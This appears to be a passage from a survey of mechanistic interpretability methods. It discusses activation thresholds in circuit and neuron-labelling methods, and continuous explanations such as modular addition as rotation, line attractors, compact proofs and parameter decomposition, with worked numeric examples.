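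*InversionView* (2024) recommends a more cautious way to set the threshold for how close two activations must be for their inputs to count as the same. Researchers should first study how the activations are arranged, then choose a threshold that summarizes that arrangement and reflects differences the model can probably use, and finally test the resulting explanation by experiment. Causal scrubbing would be one such test.

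### AND, OR and ADDER gates

What can be left out of a circuit also depends on how its components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate, using two kinds of interchange intervention, often called patching. *Noising* runs the model on the normal prompt but inserts an activation from an altered prompt, such as one in which Alice rather than John gives the drink, to test whether the model needs the original activation. *Denoising* does the reverse, to test whether the normal activation is enough to restore the model's answer.

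Their toy model has two attention heads that feed one neuron. For the AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1, or 0 if removed. The neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR, where $x$ is the sum of the two outputs. For the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$.

| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Change from noising one head | Change from denoising one head |
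|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising misses OR gates because the second head still produces the output when the first is noised, while denoising misses AND gates because restoring one head has no effect without the other. With noising, ACDC keeps one of the two heads in an OR gate, depending on the search order. A method that uses a gradient to estimate each connection's effect, with all the others in place, finds neither head. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to leave out backups like the heads that take over copying names in GPT-2 Small.

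Chen and colleagues therefore search by both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that look at the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same job. Removing a circuit found using both searches reduced the model's performance on the task more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. But the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output.

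These labels describe what happens when an input is present or absent, but as with the wheels-and-windows neuron, each label holds only for inputs of the right size. If each head feeding the toy AND neuron outputs 2 instead of 1, the neuron outputs 3 with both heads, 1 with one and 0 with neither. Noising one head then lowers the output by 2 and denoising one raises it by 1, so both searches can find the connection, and the method would label the gate an ADDER. The toy OR neuron also adds its inputs if each head outputs 0.4.

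The cutoffs also affect the labels. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising list and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by making both lists the same length. The proportions of the three kinds still depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each, while a method that learns which connections to prune found far more ADDER connections than connections of either other kind.

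ADDER gates also had the largest effect on the output, partly because the method counts a connection as ADDER only if it has a large enough effect in both searches. Weak connections are therefore more likely to end up in the other two groups. This makes the result weaker evidence that much of the circuit adds up graded contributions.

### The top half percent of a neuron's activations

Methods that label neurons put a threshold on activations, whereas circuit searches put one on effects. Network Dissection records a neuron's activation at every position in a large collection of images and counts only the highest 0.5% as on. It then compares the positions that are on with regions that people have labeled, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of positions that are both on and inside the labeled region, divided by the number that are either.

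For example, suppose there are 1,000 images with 100 positions each. The neuron is on at 500 of the 100,000 positions. If lamps cover 1,000 positions and the neuron is on at 200 of them, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{200}{500 + 1{,}000 - 200} \approx 0.15$$

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector when its IoU exceeds 0.04. This neuron would easily qualify as a lamp detector, since an overlap of 58 positions would be enough. Yet it is off at 80% of the lamp positions, and there is no lamp at 60% of the positions where it is on.

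The threshold also limits which labels a neuron can get. If sky covers 20,000 positions and the neuron's activation is higher at all of them than anywhere else, its top 500 positions all show sky. But when only those 500 count as on, the IoU is 500/20,000, or 0.025, which is too low for the neuron to qualify as a sky detector. With the top 20% counted as on, its IoU would be 1.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cutoff changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. They don't vary the 0.5% activation threshold. *Net2Vec* (2018) used the same threshold to match earlier work, as did Mu and Andreas for their image network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 cutoff as surprisingly low and objects that the method doesn't test whether removing a neuron would affect how the network handles the concept.

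Network Dissection provides evidence for a discrete inventory. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of a layer with 256 neurons, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Individual neurons therefore match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Both counts used the same thresholds, so the comparison doesn't depend on neurons being truly on or off.

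Mu and Andreas raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 by allowing formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. At the average of 0.099, a neuron and its formula still overlap on only about a tenth of the positions that either covers.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) counts any activation above 0 as on in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Several of its printed examples have activations between 19 and 32, but an activation of 0.1 would count the same. The paper also changes inputs to target particular neurons and alter the network's predictions. This tests whether the formulas used to explain neurons are useful, but not whether the size of the activation matters. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural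 NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that the 2020 paper did not validate whether the formulas are true to the network.

### Different formulas at different levels

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined activations outside the top half percent. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. One neuron responded to streets at several activation levels, and the settings became more specific as activation rose. Another neuron's labels involved windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

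The researchers themselves judged that about 85% of 128 neurons had unrelated labels across the five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found this for 31% of neurons, using only the highest activations. The higher figure is partly due to uninformative labels in the lowest range, where 93% of neurons had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Such formulas also appeared in every range of untrained networks. The lowest range nevertheless had the highest average IoU, 0.27 compared with 0.09 in the top range, because both its formulas and its activations covered so much of the images. A high IoU is therefore not enough to show that a neuron has learned a concept.

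Changing the threshold also changed the kind of label. Labels were more often colors when more activations counted as on, and more often objects when fewer did. La Rosa and colleagues doubt that size explains this, because colors and objects cover similar areas on average, but IoU depends on the total area over all images. In Network Dissection's image collection, each color appears in about 59,000 images on average and each object in about 500, so a strict threshold would work against colors for this reason alone, as in the sky example. The difference between trained and untrained networks is better evidence that activation levels carry meaning.

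They also set the activations in one range at a time to zero and found that the network's prediction changed in 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8% of cases, from the lowest range to the highest. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Each top activation matters more on average, but a label that fits only those activations ignores others that the network also uses. This test, too, only removes activations, so it doesn't show whether all the activations within a range could take the same value without changing the prediction.

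Newer methods of this kind still start from a range of activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that earlier searches might miss the highest-scoring formula. Its guarantee applies to the on/off version of the neuron, after someone has chosen the range.

### Which scores can recognize a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They took neurons whose correct label was known or well supported and made the label worse in two ways. In one test they deleted half of the concept's occurrences at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the other they added false occurrences until the total doubled, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests, and they required it to do so for more than 90% of neurons.

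In one example, a neuron is on for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and off for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". In the most common method, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This method also gives "animal" a perfect score, since every pet is an animal. The opposite method measures what share of a concept's examples activate the neuron, and it gives "dog" a perfect score. IoU (intersection over union) gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

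Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many of the others failed because most concepts are rare. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling its occurrences barely affects a score that counts every input where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent as a match. The rank correlation that Templeton and colleagues used for SAE latents, measured on a mixture of top and random examples, also failed.

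A further test measured how well each score separates right labels from wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, and IoU and F1 both 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that turning activations into 0s and 1s loses useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron. The test used the thresholds that worked best on a separate set of neurons, so a threshold taken from earlier work, such as 0.5%, could do worse. Even a good score doesn't show whether later layers use the size of the activation.

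### Thresholds in explanations from 2026

*CSP-Atlas* counts a value in an MLP's output as active if its size exceeds a small threshold, whatever its sign, so −3 and 3 are treated the same. It then keeps the neurons that are active for one kind of Python element in every context it tries, such as all 63 built-in functions. *CSP-Atlas* argues that no neurons would be kept if the activity were random, but that depends on the threshold. If a random neuron is active half the time, the chance that it is active in all 63 cases is about one in $10^{19}$. If a lower threshold makes it active 95% of the time, the chance is 4%, and about 80 of the 2,048 neurons in each of the eight layers would be kept by chance. *CSP-Atlas* also subtracts neurons that respond to the bare keyword, which removes some that are active for almost everything.

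Yu and colleagues come closer to testing replaceability. They look for a short list of conditions of the form "this neuron has this value" that keeps a model's next token the same when the prompt changes. In Gemma-2-2B, fixing one or two neurons on average preserved the output on 92% of altered prompts in a sentence sentiment task and 93% in a fact completion task.

However, the fixed value is 6.5 times the neuron's highest activation on any version of the prompt. Suppose a neuron reaches at most 4 and adds 0.3 to the preferred token's score per unit of activation. In unmodified runs it adds at most 1.2, which can't overcome a rival token's lead of 3. Fixed at 26, it adds 7.8, which overcomes that lead by itself. The result shows that the neuron can control the output, but the neuron never reaches the fixed value in unmodified runs, so the result can't explain why the model chose that token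 in them.

*The Sign Code* is the only item in the sample that replaces activations throughout a network and reports the effect on accuracy. It kept the sign of every activation in an image classifier and replaced every size with an independent random number. A ResNet-18 with ten classes still classified 93–95% of images correctly, about the same as with the original sizes. Flipping 20% of the signs instead reduced accuracy to roughly 10%, the same as guessing.

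This doesn't establish that the network computes with signs alone. In the first experiment, the researchers recorded the signs from a normal run and restored them at every layer, because random sizes in one layer would otherwise flip signs in the next. The sizes therefore help determine later signs, and the experiment didn't fully test whether they can be replaced, since the restored signs came from a computation that used the original sizes. The two experiments are also unequal, because the researchers didn't restore the later layers after flipping signs. Still, by the end of the computation, the signs seem to contain nearly everything needed to identify the class.

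*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports on image classifiers whose last internal layer is meant to represent concepts as present or absent. In one version, switching to a step function only after training substantially reduced accuracy. The best-performing version used an activation function designed to approach a step during training.

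## Ways to explain continuous computation

If rounding an activation harms a network, an explanation has to keep the activation's unrounded value. A complete explanation of this kind needs the quantities the network represents, the functions that link them, a limit on the explanation's error, and the range of inputs for which that limit holds. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaking supplies the quantities, functions and range of inputs, but it has measured errors rather than a proven limit.

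The error limit matters because a continuous explanation is nearly always slightly wrong. Unless a researcher states how much error is acceptable, almost no measurement can count as evidence against the explanation.

### Addition as rotation

The most complete example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from the weights and activations.

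The network turns each number into an angle. With a modulus of 7, each unit is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and totals beyond a full turn wrap around, as modular addition requires.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. If $w$ is the angle per unit, these identities give the sine and cosine for the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
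$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 3 and 5, the cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and the sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782, the values for 51.4 degrees, which is the angle for 1.

The network then scores every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer, the output layer only has to compute a weighted sum.

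With a large modulus, neighboring answers get nearly equal scores, so the network repeats the calculation at several frequencies. The table shows the scores for a modulus of 7, where each unit is two sevenths of a turn at frequency 2.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
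| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The real network used mainly five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer's total score is 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than random guessing. Replacing the network's scores with the weighted sum reduced the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The weighted sum is therefore slightly better at addition than the network, so as an explanation it leaves out some of what the network does.

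It also leaves out one of the linking functions. The identities require multiplying cosines, but a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output closely matched the required products, but they did not show how the neurons produce them.

### Neurons as terms of an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related transformer that adds modulo 59. Its attention is fixed, so the MLP receives the average of the two numbers' points on the circle. With $s = w(a+b)/2$, that average is

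$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\,(\cos s,\ \sin s)$$

The average points in the direction $s$, which is half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. If the factor in front is negative, the average is rotated by an extra half turn, but doubling makes this a full turn, so the resulting angle is the same.

Each neuron has its own phase $\phi_i$, an angle that its weights determine. Apart from the common factor, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(\cos(s + \phi_i))$, and its output weight for answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$. If the phases cover the circle, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

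$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the score the network needs to compute. This works because ReLU removes the negative half of the cosine wave, and the remaining bumps contain a component with twice the frequency, which the output weights pick out. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, with a height that depends on the neuron's activation and a width that depends on the sizes of its weights.

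Even five neurons can do this fairly well. Suppose their phases are 72 degrees apart and the task is again 3 + 5 modulo 7, so $s$ is 205.7 degrees. The table shows each neuron's contribution to the score for the answer 1, without the common factor.

| Phase | Activation | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.623 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.134 | −0.964 | −0.129 |
| 144° | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
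| 216° | 0.474 | −0.551 | −0.261 |
| 288° | 0 | −0.045 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.531. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle, $2\pi/5$, gives 0.667, which matches the exact integral, $2/3$. The next-highest answer gets 0.43.

In this example, rounding every active neuron to 1 would change the highest-scoring answer from 1 to 5. With very many neurons, it would make every answer score nearly zero, because a wave that is on for exactly half of each turn has no component at twice the frequency. A threshold halfway up the wave would preserve that component, but it would turn off all the neurons for a frequency whenever the common factor fell below one half.

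Yip and colleagues bound the error using the fact that the slope of the curve being integrated never exceeds 2. The curve therefore can't differ from a rectangle's height by more than twice the distance from the phase of that rectangle's neuron. They add up these limits to get a bound that holds for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, without running the network on any of them. A further term covers output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

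For the four main frequencies, the bound was 0.48 to 0.70 of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. A bound of 1 would be useless, since an explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if all the errors were in the same direction, but errors from rectangles that are too wide partly cancel errors from those that are too narrow. The bound also limits the error in the scores, not the number of wrong answers. At a single frequency, the right answer's score exceeds the next-highest score by only 0.6%, so even the actual error could change their order, and the network has to combine several frequencies.

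The integral alone didn't fully account for the network's scores. It predicts that all the scores are close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the common factor is then close to zero. But the formula explained only 86% of the variance in the real scores with this factor, and 98% without it. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. This frequency adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))$, which is largest exactly when the common factor is zero.

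They also trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in these the actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies. Other networks may need a different explanation, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings leads to different circuits. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers.

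### Fixed points and line attractors

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so researchers can study it as a dynamical system, much as physicists study a pendulum. They look for *fixed points*, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point $h^*$, a linear formula approximates the update $F$:

$$F(h) \approx h^* + J\,(h - h^*)$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of the update's derivatives at $h^*$. Its eigenvalues determine how long a disturbance lasts in each direction. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 0.1% of the disturbance remains after ten steps, while with 0.99, about 90% remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

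A *line attractor* is a line of fixed or nearly fixed points. The eigenvalue is close to 1 along the line and smaller in other directions, so after a disturbance the network's state returns to the line but keeps its new position along it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found such lines in recurrent networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Positive and negative words push the hidden state in opposite directions along the line, so its position reflects the total evidence so far. The network uses the final position to classify the review.

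A line attractor removes errors that push the state off the line, but like the network that counted ones, it can't correct errors in its total. This is enough for judging a review, where a small error in the total rarely matters.

The linear formula is accurate only near the fixed points, and its error grows as a word pushes the state further from them. The method also doesn't transfer directly to transformers. One can treat a transformer's layers as time steps, but each layer has its own weights, so a layer may change a vector that the previous layer left unchanged.

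### Proofs and estimates of behavior

A proof can bound the error of a whole network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The transformers have one attention head and no MLP, and they output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

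The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller and copies what it attends to. If the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. The proof doesn't need to treat the head as "selecting the maximum", because it uses the actual attention weights and checks that the right answer still gets the highest score.

Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs use parts of the explanation. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

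| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some components barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. The last two proofs are about equally long, but knowing which components barely vary doubles the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it.

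The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. The attention scores come almost entirely from one direction, which represents the size of a number. But several matrices together produce these scores, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Larger networks have more places for such errors to build up.

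*Heuristic arguments* give up the guarantee and estimate typical behavior instead. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

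$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the average output is 1.40. Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 1. The method also tracks how activations vary together and, for more accuracy, how their distribution departs from a normal one.

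For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as averaging over sampled inputs. It also helps with rare events, which a sample may not contain. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated to within 30% the probability of events 100 times rarer than one in $N$, using about as much compute as running $N$ samples.

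These results are for untrained networks. Training can create relations among activations that the method would miss if it tracked only a few statistics. For example, two random bits and their XOR are uncorrelated in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. An estimate based on averages and pairwise correlations might put the chance that all three are 1 at one in eight, when it is actually zero. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the algorithm hints about which relations to track, and expects this step to be much harder. It is pursuing the conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any such quantity at least as well as random sampling can. *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle.

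### Weights and polynomials as units of explanation

Most of the methods in earlier sections divide up a network's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up its weights, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends in the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $u_c$, so it carries a graded value. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. The researchers train the decomposition so that removing the unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. They use an adversarial search to look for the combinations that change the output most.

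They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents overall and about 205 at any one token. When they made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active latents in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The stable number is evidence of a discrete set of subcomponents, although each one is a piece of the weights that can be active to different degrees rather than just on or off. They tested only one small language model.

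The adversarial search also showed that one explanation was too simple. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents on their own raised this to 0.895, but when the search restored the worst combination of other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress rival predictions. A graph optimized to withstand the search had 150 subcomponents.

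The full decomposition is not very robust either. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far its predictions differ from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps. The graphs also show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another. They lack the functions that link the quantities, so one can't calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as future work.

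Bilinear autoencoders provide explicit formulas, but for what a network represents rather than for how it computes. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is a product of two weighted sums of the activation vector $x$:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

An ordinary SAE latent measures position along a straight direction, but sums of these products can describe curves. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is constant on a circle centered at the origin. At angle $\theta$ on that circle, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$ are proportional to $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. The addition network uses many neurons to approximate this same doubling of the angle.

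Because the formulas are explicit, researchers can compare and combine latents without collecting examples of when each one is active. Dooms and Gauderis used only the autoencoder's weights to find a small subspace in which the first digits of years form a circle and another in which different senses of "new" form a triangle. But the products are the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the latents can't distinguish an activation from its negative. More complicated curves may also need higher-degree polynomials.

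### Accuracy and simplicity

The table compares the methods by the four requirements.

| Method | Quantities | Linking functions | Error | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | Angles | Trigonometric identities and an integral | Proven limit on the scores, about ten times or more the true error | All pairs of numbers |
| Line attractors | Position along a line | Linear updates | Small only near the fixed points | Word sequences that keep the state near the line |
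| Compact proofs | Attention and answer scores | The network's own formulas, simplified | Proven minimum accuracy | All inputs |
| Heuristic arguments | Averages and correlations | Formulas for each layer | Typical error over random weights | A stated random distribution |
| Parameter decomposition | Subcomponent activations | Mostly missing | Measured under ablation | Ordinary text |
| Bilinear autoencoders | Products of weighted sums | Formulas for representations only | Reconstruction error | Activations like those in training |

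One objection is that a continuous explanation can meet all four requirements and still be too complicated to understand. A list of means and correlations for thousands of neurons may predict behavior well without giving a person any idea of how the network works. A short list of on/off features may be less accurate, but people can remember and reason about it.

Some of this complexity comes from a poor choice of quantities. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies about equally, and did not attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the frequency pattern becomes sparse when the numbers are first reordered. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting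 from zero. For example, 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the position of the number 5. This is the right answer because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network was again doing addition on a circle, but the usual analysis had placed the numbers around the circle in the wrong order. Some complicated computations may not have such a simple form.

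Another approach is to combine continuous and discrete explanations, using continuous quantities up to the point where the network produces a discrete output. The addition network computes with angles and then picks the highest of 113 scores. The sentiment networks add up evidence along a line and then output a label. In the bracket circuit, a graded average determines whether the network writes one closing bracket or two. Each of these explanations is understandable in a sentence or two, and the continuous part predicts failures that the discrete rule doesn't, such as the bracket circuit's mistakes on long lists.

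The error limit then determines where the discrete part is reliable. If every score in the explanation is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the explanation correctly predicts the network's choice whenever its top score leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the example with a modulus of 7, using all three frequencies gives a lead of 3.5, so the prediction is guaranteed to be correct if every error is below 1.75. Using only the first frequency reduces the lead to 0.38, so every error must be below 0.19.

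A hybrid explanation is simple only if a few continuous quantities lead to the decision. Choosing between "her" and other words is also a discrete decision, but the graph that explains it has 150 subcomponents, and the researchers did not try to understand all of them.
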